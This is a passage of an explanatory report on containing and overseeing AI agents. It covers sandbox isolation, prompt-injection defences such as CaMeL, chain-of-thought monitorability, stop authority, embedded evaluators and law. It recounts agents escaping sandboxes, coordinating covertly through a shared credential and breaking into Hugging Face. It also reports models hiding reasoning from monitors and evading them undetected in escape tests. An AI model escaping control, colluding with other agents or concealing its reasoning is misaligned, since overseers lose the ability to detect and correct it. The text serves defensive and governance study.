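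OpenAI's research environment lacked this separation in spring 2026. That summer its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many agents had used the same credential for the internal package server. The credential let them write to the server as well as read from it, so they could leave each other messages without exploiting any flaw. In June, agents found a flaw that let them exchange the shared credential for an administrator's. OpenAI removed the credential from new work in early July, but within days agents got onto the internet through a different flaw in the same server. Giving each agent its own read-only credential would have made it harder for them to exchange messages, but it would not have fixed the server's flaws.

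Isolation limits what an agent can do to the machine it runs on. Many sandboxes are containers, which keep programs apart but let them share the core of one operating system, so a single flaw in that core can let a program escape. A virtual machine gives each sandbox a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program that takes over that operating system still has to defeat the software that divides the real hardware among the virtual machines, which usually offers fewer ways to attack it. But virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly than containers.

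A virtual machine does not help if a system connected to it is badly defended. On July 9, two of OpenAI's agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls stopped one of them from reaching the internet, but it then bypassed those controls through the package server.

### OpenAI's rebuilt research sandboxes

OpenAI published a new design in the same technical report in August 2026. The design accounts for the possibility that agents could compromise any single sandbox, service or machine, including through flaws nobody has found yet.

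Code that OpenAI considers high-risk or untrusted must now run inside virtual machines. Two network barriers surround that code, one at the sandbox and one in the computer cluster's infrastructure. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox and disables the barrier there still has to get past the second barrier. Further controls are meant to prevent a hijacked program from rewriting its own network rules.

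OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that sandboxes can still reach. This may be the most important change, because the package server was one of them. Under the new rules, high-risk work may not reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Other research projects may be allowed to use that service to fetch live pages, case by case.

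The report describes work in progress and does not measure how well the barriers hold. Anyone judging the design should look for common-cause failures, such as a flaw in software that both barriers run, or a single administrator password that lets someone reconfigure both. The web-page service needs the same scrutiny because many sandboxes can reach it, as they could the package server.

### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

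Isolation does not stop an agent from misusing access it is supposed to have, as when an email assistant obeys an instruction planted in a message.

One remedy is to divide the agent. Kim and colleagues distinguish planners, which break a task into steps, from actors, which carry them out. In simple agents, one model does both. The software developer Simon Willison proposed a stricter division called the dual LLM (large language model) pattern. A privileged model chooses the actions but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. According to *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), the pattern puts the quarantined model's results into sealed variables, which the user can read but the privileged model cannot.

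This stops planted text from choosing the agent's actions, but the text can still corrupt the values those actions use. If the quarantined model reads a forged invoice and returns a thief's account number, the system will pay the thief even though the privileged model never processed the invoice.

### How CaMeL blocks an action

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) addresses this weakness with information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts what it may influence. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends the system and describes how its parts work together.

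Suppose a laboratory employee asks an agent to "send the fix for Acme's bug to whoever reported it". The bug report came from outside the laboratory and contains a hidden instruction to send the fix to an attacker's address.

CaMeL fixes the plan first. The privileged model sees only the employee's request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line, and only the interpreter can call tools. It attaches labels called capabilities to every value, recording the value's source and who may read it. In this example, the first three lines of the plan might produce these labels:

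| Line of the plan | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch Acme's bug report | Acme | The laboratory and Acme |
| Have the quarantined model find the reporter's address in it | Acme | The laboratory and Acme |
| Open the file that contains the fix | The laboratory | The laboratory and two named people at Acme |

The fourth and last line emails the file to the address. The hidden instruction cannot add a fifth line that opens the password file, because the privileged model finished the plan before anything read the bug report.

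The attacker's remaining option is to make the quarantined model return the wrong address. So before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function written in advance for the email tool. The policy receives the proposed action, its inputs and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". This policy allows the email only if the recipient is one of the file's permitted readers. The attacker is not, so the interpreter blocks the email. The check does not depend on a language model recognising suspicious text.

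*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) puts this kind of protection on a mathematical footing with a noninterference theorem. In simplified form, let *t* be the trusted input to a program *f*, let *u* and *u′* be any two untrusted inputs, and let *T* pick out the trusted part of the result. Then

*T*(*f*(*t*, *u*)) = *T*(*f*(*t*, *u′*)).

An attacker who controls *u* therefore cannot change anything the system labels as trusted. In the paper's email example, an injected prompt cannot alter the subject or body of a message. The recipient's address came from an untrusted email, so it keeps its untrusted label.

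The guarantee has limits. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the plan is safe from planted text only as long as the quarantined model has no control over which steps run. This is hard to ensure for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because it often has to look at the screen before choosing the next click. The protection also depends on how well the policy is written. In the example, the attacker could still direct the file to the wrong one of the two permitted people at Acme. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) adds that the CaMeL paper acknowledges some remaining side channels. For instance, whether an email goes out at all can reveal something about the data behind the decision.

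### What information-flow control costs

Rules that block dangerous actions also block useful ones. *SPA* (2026) measured this effect in another system that plans before it reads untrusted data, using AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks, such as banking and travel booking, with attacks planted in the data. Adding information-flow control reduced the number of successful attacks from four of 949 (about 0.4%) to none, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%.

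Most of the loss came from plans the system blocked. The information-flow check stopped about 53% of trials, typically because the plan would have passed one tool's untrusted output to a tool that requires trusted input. Many legitimate tasks need to do this, including the one in which the agent takes an address from a bug report.

SPA has its own policies, so these figures do not measure CaMeL. They suggest, however, that fixing the plan in advance provided nearly all the protection, and that stopping the last four attacks reduced task completion by 24 percentage points. That tradeoff would be poor for an assistant that recommends restaurants but might be good for one that moves money, and all four successful attacks were in the banking tasks.

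*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, predicts that the loss of usefulness from such defenses will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that the defenses block fewer useful actions when only particular agents have the sensitive tools. The other agents can read untrusted text freely because they have little to misuse. This analysis used no language model, so it compares ways of arranging agents but doesn't measure how real agents perform.

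*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* argues that this separation is too strict. Under both CaMeL and the dual LLM pattern, no context returns from the quarantined model to the privileged one, so the planner cannot change its plan if the bug report mentions that an earlier fix failed. The paper proposes letting data return in restricted types, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list. These types have no room for a sentence of instructions, though a false number could still mislead the planner.

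*CaMeLoT* adds rules about the order of actions, and a builder can check a plan against them before it runs. A rule might require approval before any payment, or require the agent to close every account it opens. The design patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) give up generality for security by constraining agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted on Willison's weblog).

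### Broad agents, bounded services and predictors

Developers face the same choice when they design a model. At present they mostly build agents that accept almost any task and decide for themselves how to do it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes leading systems as carrying out long, multi-step tasks with growing autonomy.

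A broad agent avoids the mistakes and delays that arise when specialised programs pass work to each other or wait for a person, but it does not reduce the risk of misdirected goals. The design relies on training to give the agent acceptable aims, or on the surrounding layers to catch the failure when training does not. If both fail, the agent can apply all its abilities to the wrong goal.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed an alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In this model, many systems each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited resources and a definite end. Some of these services develop new ones. Drexler argued that together they could eventually do everything a general agent could, without any single system pursuing long-term goals across the whole range of tasks.

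This removes the risk that one misdirected system controls every ability. It also makes checking easier, because the service that reviews a design doesn't have to share memory or goals with the one that produced it. The proposal assumes that people can divide most work into tasks with clear limits, and that the services will stay separate. OpenAI's agents were also supposed to work separately, but they used the package server to cooperate. OpenAI thinks they learned this from training with a collaboration tool, where working with other agents is beneficial. The surrounding system therefore has to enforce the limits on each service.

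Bounded services may also lose to broad agents in the market. A programmer tracking down a fault moves constantly between reading code, running tests and questioning the customer. If a separate service handles each activity, some context is lost at every handover. A company can avoid this by adding a service that plans the whole job and calls the others as needed, but the combined system is then itself an agent. The spread of broad agents by 2026 counts against Drexler's proposal as a forecast, though the proposal remains a sensible design for work that divides cleanly, such as translation or sorting support tickets.

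Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates knowledge from action. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe it as a system that forms theories about the world and answers questions with explicit uncertainty, but does not pursue goals. Ideally, it would judge a proposed action by averaging over every theory that fits the evidence:

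P(harm | action, evidence) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | evidence).

Suppose a system is deciding whether to install a software patch. Under one theory, which has a probability of 90%, the chance of harm is 0.1%. Under a rival theory, which has a probability of 10%, it is 20%. The average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. If the safety limit is 1%, the system withholds the patch, whereas a system that used only the more probable theory would install it.

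In Lu and Bengio's proposed design, software separate from the predictor, called a scaffold, would receive a goal and propose actions. The predictor would estimate their consequences, and fixed criteria would determine whether each action goes ahead, needs human approval or is replaced by a safer alternative. Training rewards the predictor for matching the evidence and never for the effects of its predictions after deployment, so it should have no incentive to manipulate people to make a forecast come true. The training data also record who made each claim. A company's statement that its product is safe therefore counts as evidence that the company said so, but doesn't settle whether the product is safe.

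The design would remove one source of deception and power-seeking by not training the model to achieve outcomes. It assumes that developers can train such a predictor at the scale of today's leading models, and that its estimates will be accurate for actions unlike any in its training data. Dung and Mai say substantial research is needed to establish whether the design can be combined with standard training methods.

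The "safety tax" is the performance or money that a developer gives up for safety. An extreme example is a rule to build only AI systems no more capable than those of 2010. The rule would prevent catastrophe if everyone followed it, but many developers would not, because stronger systems have such large benefits. Scientist AI has a milder version of this problem if its predictor costs more to train or if checking every action slows an agent down.

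A predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. A programmer can write a loop that lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate which is most likely to achieve a goal, carries it out and starts again. This is consistent with Lu and Bengio's design, which places the agency in the scaffold and uses the predictor as a guard. But the system's safety then depends on the scaffold and its criteria, and anyone who stole or bought the predictor could leave the criteria out. Even with the criteria in place, an agent that can submit many proposals may eventually find a harmful one that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. Limiting how often the agent may resubmit a rejected action would reduce that danger.

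### Readable and hidden reasoning

Many models write working notes, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These notes give overseers evidence of what a model intends before it acts. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the chain of thought outperform those that see only actions, and that longer chains are usually easier to monitor.

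Written reasoning is useful to overseers because current models need it for hard problems. A typical language model produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed number of layers. With 100 layers, the model can perform at most 100 layer steps in sequence before it has to write something. With 1,000 tokens of notes, it can perform 100,000 steps, and a monitor gets a readable token after every 100. A model that carried its reasoning forward as internal numbers could perform as many steps without writing anything until the end. Researchers can examine those numbers, but the numbers are much harder to interpret than sentences.

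A model's readable text can be incomplete or dishonest. The model can solve an easy problem without writing anything down, or leave incriminating details out of its notes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor and colleagues report that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

AISI measured this with mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing out their working. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take about six. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of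 words.

Another test shows what overseers lose if they cannot read a model's reasoning. Models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of attempts by a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off succeeded undetected, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The pre-release model refused to try in 64% of all runs. If every other run counts as an attempt, about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A stronger sandbox therefore stops some escapes and makes the others easier to detect.

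In September 2026, press reports attributed part of the decline to Astra's architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that part of the model uses "recurrent depth", or a looped transformer, which runs information through the same layers several times before the model writes the next token. The method saves computing power but moves some reasoning out of the text.

OpenAI's publications support a narrower claim about Astra's behavior. In safety documentation quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". In one evaluation, merely telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. OpenAI concludes in its safety overview that models of Astra's class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, but most of the evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to evade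 them. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary-looking text.

None of this shows that looping caused the decline. Reece (2026), in *Astra*, quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that monitoring was becoming more fragile "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the looping as a rumour. He thinks Astra's notes are shorter because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and needs to write down less. The introduction to a Chinese translation of his article, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, reports that Pachocki also said the depth of computation in current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Doubling the 100-layer stack would allow 200 steps between tokens, far fewer than the 100,000 that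 a page or two of notes makes possible.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some changes in architecture make models better at reasoning without written steps, as does improving their text prediction in initial training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. If so, refusing to build looped models would slow the decline in monitorability but not stop it.

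*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already recommended that developers consider how their design decisions affect monitoring. Doing so may carry its own safety tax, because a developer that rejects a looped design also gives up the savings in computing power. A company that buys its model has no say in that decision, but it can ask the developer how much the model can do without written reasoning. If the model can do a lot, the company can give it fewer permissions and a stronger sandbox.

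## Giving people and institutions the power to see, decide and stop

Suppose a monitor reports at two in the morning that one of the laboratory's 1,000 agents is trying to reach the store of model weights. An engineer sees the alert, but the agent is part of another team's run, which has already cost two million dollars, and the engineer does not know who may end it. The engineer messages the team and waits until morning. The laboratory had someone awake who saw the alert, but it had not given that person the authority to stop the run.

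### Who may change a safeguard, start a run or stop one

A developer can settle such questions before an emergency. The laboratory might divide its decisions like this:

| Decision | Who takes it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Change a safeguard, such as a network rule | A security engineer, with a second person's approval | Hours or days |
| Start a risky run | The research lead, once a safety reviewer from another team agrees | Days |
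| Stop a run | Any one person on duty | Minutes |
| Restart a stopped run | A security engineer and a senior manager from outside the research team | After an investigation |

Under the principle of separation of duties, nobody should be able to complete a sensitive task alone, so changing a safeguard takes two people. A researcher can request looser sandbox restrictions but cannot apply them. If one employee in 100 would take a bribe, two approvers picked at random would both take one in about 1 in 10,000 cases. The benefit shrinks if the second approver approves 40 requests a day without reading them, or if both people report to a manager who needs the run finished by Friday.

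Any AI agent with administrator rights can forge an approval that exists only as a database entry. OpenAI's agents obtained such rights on a research cluster in July 2026. Approvals are safer if each approver has to confirm them on a physical device that no agent can operate.

A single person should be able to stop a run, because stopping one unnecessarily wastes some time and money, while letting one continue when it should be stopped may cause irreversible damage. Staff also need to believe that they will not suffer for a false alarm, or they will not use their authority to stop a run.

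### OpenAI's half-hour rules

OpenAI published rules of this kind after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a staged monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the order of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity.

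The most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In late June, staff who investigated an alert about the agents had advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

Software can do a lot in an hour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over the two and a half days of the break-in, or nearly 300 an hour. If the laboratory's agents had reached the weights and the staff used both half-hours in full, the agents could send out 450 gigabytes over a gigabit connection, almost half of the model. A cap of one megabit a second would reduce that to a thousandth. The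 hour also starts only when the monitor detects something, so it never starts if the monitor misses the activity.

Parts of the procedure were unfinished when OpenAI published its technical report on the incident later that month. Engineers were still building a mechanism to end an evaluation automatically if no one answered the page, and a tool to halt every evaluation of a given type across the company. OpenAI had also not yet specified which behaviours require escalation and who may isolate systems, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

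Two higher-level bodies review this work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to management, but the decisions remain with executives who are also responsible for releasing products. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees the company's practices.

### Staff who raise the alarm

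Employees can notice things that no monitor is built to find, such as a reviewer who approves everything. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect staff from retaliation for concerns they raise in good faith and expects managers to pass on serious issues promptly. It has also run an anonymous reporting line since April 2024 and recognises employees' right to go to government agencies. But the company's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, so this internal process helps little if the complaint is about senior management.

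AIWI, a group that advises whistleblowers in the AI industry, warns that reporting a problem internally may increase the whistleblower's personal risk. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This shows that people who use their company's official channel face retaliation, which is a reason to provide a second channel outside management's control. It does not prove that internal reporting is more dangerous than going to a regulator, since most people probably tell their employer first.

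### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

An engineer on duty can stop a run that is visibly going wrong. Deciding whether to build a more dangerous model takes longer, and a developer that waits until the model is nearly ready will have to decide with a launch date approaching. Safety frameworks are policies meant to prevent this. In them, a developer names dangerous capabilities in advance and commits to putting certain safeguards in place before it goes further with a model that reaches those capabilities.

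OpenAI first published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The upper two levels are High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
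- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, because it could do serious damage from inside the laboratory. Applying the definition takes judgement, because nobody has specified how many systems count as "many" or how strong a defence makes a target "hardened", and developers have to infer what a model could do in the world from a limited set of tests.

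### The Astra pause of August 2026

The July break-in was one of two reasons OpenAI slowed down that summer. Immediately after it, OpenAI paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use internet tools, and checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, while it strengthened the research environment and extended its monitoring.

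The second was Astra, a model still in development that was not involved in the break-in. On August 6 OpenAI concluded from preliminary tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day, paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

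On August 18 OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Meanwhile, it used smaller runs to test the model's behaviour and the new safeguards. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never paused any part of its development over safety concerns before. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent.

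The large run restarted on August 28, and OpenAI formally rated the model Critical on September 1 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). By then the evidence was much stronger. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the host computer.

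OpenAI judged that its new safeguards made Astra safe enough to release, though it continued to hold back some smaller experimental training runs. Its evidence included decoy tests modelled on the July incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement on a known failure, but weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in situations OpenAI did not think to test.

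OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, with large differences between types of work. Inference means running a model to produce text and actions. Forlini describes this as an average 20% burden on aspects of training, so the whole training bill rises by less than 20%. If a run spends $8 million on monitored inference and $2 million on updating the model, monitoring adds about $1.6 million, or 16% of the original $10 million. OpenAI has given no figure for the pause itself, saying only that the security work brought "great cost and delays".

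The episode is good evidence that a safety framework can slow a developer down. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, more than three weeks before it was confident that it had. But OpenAI had also written the threshold, run the tests, designed the remedies and decided when they were good enough. The framework had also done little to prevent the break-in. Astra was the first model to be rated Critical, so the strictest requirements had not applied to the models that attacked Hugging Face.

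### Outside evaluators with a desk in the building

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a company that studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that testing a model reveals little about the many risks that depend on its developer's procedures, such as whether the developer's monitors cover every internal use.

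For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had access to developers' most capable internal models, including unedited chains of thought, but the developers approved which non-public information it could disclose. The Decoder reports that the exercise covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

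In September, Anthropic promised to embed evaluators in the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar pledge. On October 15, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six people, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

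OpenAI followed on November 16. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's task as finding out whether models try to subvert human control, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for bad behaviour that the company's own tests missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models.

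The right to publish without a veto is worth less if the developer can remove the evidence. The terms differ on this, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the other announcements show:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Comparable to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for six people over four months | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks |
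| Redaction | Anthropic may redact any non-public information | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Facts learned from staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
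| Openness about the limits | METR may disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depend on them | Apollo may explain how redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Transluce may disclose restrictions that affected its conclusions |

OpenAI may also ask its assessors to delay publication. Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, but it will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

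METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible and may even be a safety argument, but the redactions mean that readers have to take much of the report on trust. METR could list what was missing, so readers at least know how much was withheld.

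Critics regard OpenAI's arrangement as much weaker than Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, which makes the channel poorly suited to employees worried about management. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

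Money can also weaken an evaluator's independence, because an evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, even if its staff are honest. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, but says pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs.

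Evaluators who are given access also become insiders, and they bring the same risks as other insiders. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer that gives evaluators access to unreleased models has to secure the evaluators' computers and accounts as carefully as its own, which is a fair reason for OpenAI to provide the devices that Transluce will use.

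Transluce can take disputes about access or redaction to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but the terms it has published do not let it halt a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that if findings have little influence on actual decisions, the evaluations "may not amount to much". A developer could fix this without handing over control, for example by agreeing to suspend a run after a serious written objection from an evaluator until the board committee has considered it.

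### Finding out why an incident happened

After an aircraft accident, investigators who do not work for the airline look for the cause. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR proposed a similar process for AI. Developers would log every case in which an agent seriously defied its users or developers, and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst cases.

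Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They would also test whether the agents would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances. They would then look for the cause of the behaviour, such as a stage of training that rewarded it, and judge whether the developer's planned fix would remove that cause.

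Investigating an incident requires much more access than testing a model before release. METR wants investigators to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough inquiries, developers would retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first report so that the public learns the basic facts sooner. OpenAI agreed to let METR and another group, Redwood Research, assess its models' behaviour in the July incident, but no developer is required to allow such an assessment.

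### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. These duties bind developers whether or not they sign the voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to comply.

In the United States, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to resemble California's law. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

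| Rule | Security | Incident reports | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Protect model weights against insiders and attackers outside government, among others | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious security breach | Use independent evaluators as well as internal ones, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
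| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a similar framework | Within 72 hours | Describe the use of outside evaluators |

SB 53 also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. This makes a promise like OpenAI's a legal right for the staff the law covers.

The reporting deadlines run from the moment a developer learns of an incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two days after it detected suspicious activity, well inside the two American limits but about a week after its agents had got in. SB 53 might not have required a report, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly depends on death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only if the deception shows a materially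 greater risk of catastrophe.

The EU's AI Act has a different gap, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. An unreleased prototype carried out much of the July break-in. SB 53 does better because it requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and regularly send summaries to the state.

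The Commission has the strongest formal powers. It can demand access to a model on the market, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing. The law gives no official the power to halt a training run.

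The US federal government has no comparable statute, but it stopped two models in June 2026. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials would not disclose how the framework works. Without that information,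 developers cannot prepare to meet its standard, and the public cannot tell whether officials apply it fairly.

### Voluntary promises and legal duties

One argument for relying on developers' own commitments is that the methods are new. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) notes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. A law that fixed today's methods could force companies to keep running tests that their models have outgrown, as Astra outgrew one in August. Developers have also voluntarily given more access than any of the laws require. METR now has six people inside Anthropic, but California and New York do not require developers to let in any outsiders.

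That access has produced substantive criticism. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

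A threshold is a weak trigger for action if a developer may have crossed it without acknowledging it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz argues that developers should honour their thresholds even when they think a particular case should not count, because companies in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons to make an exception. He accepts that rules must sometimes loosen as evidence improves, since otherwise nobody would dare to make them strict, but he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule in response to a pending event.

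OpenAI's record is mixed too. In August it held back its largest training run at considerable expense, as its framework implied it should. In September Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access, but by November the offer had become much narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the pilot programme may satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, but does not fulfil Altman's promise. He hopes it will lead to the fuller access Altman promised. No regulator can compel OpenAI to provide that access, and a developer that gives outsiders less access may gain time on its rivals.

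Compulsory oversight also has weaknesses. Regulators may lack staff who understand the models, and the federal action in June shows that a government can order a stop without explaining why. These weaknesses are better reasons for a narrow law with published criteria than for having no law. Legislators could require developers to admit qualified evaluators, let the evaluators disclose what the company redacted, and fund them through a common levy, while leaving the choice of tests to them. The law could build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that Transluce will use to describe its working conditions at OpenAI, and set similar minimum conditions for every large developer.

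## Fitting the three kinds of layer together

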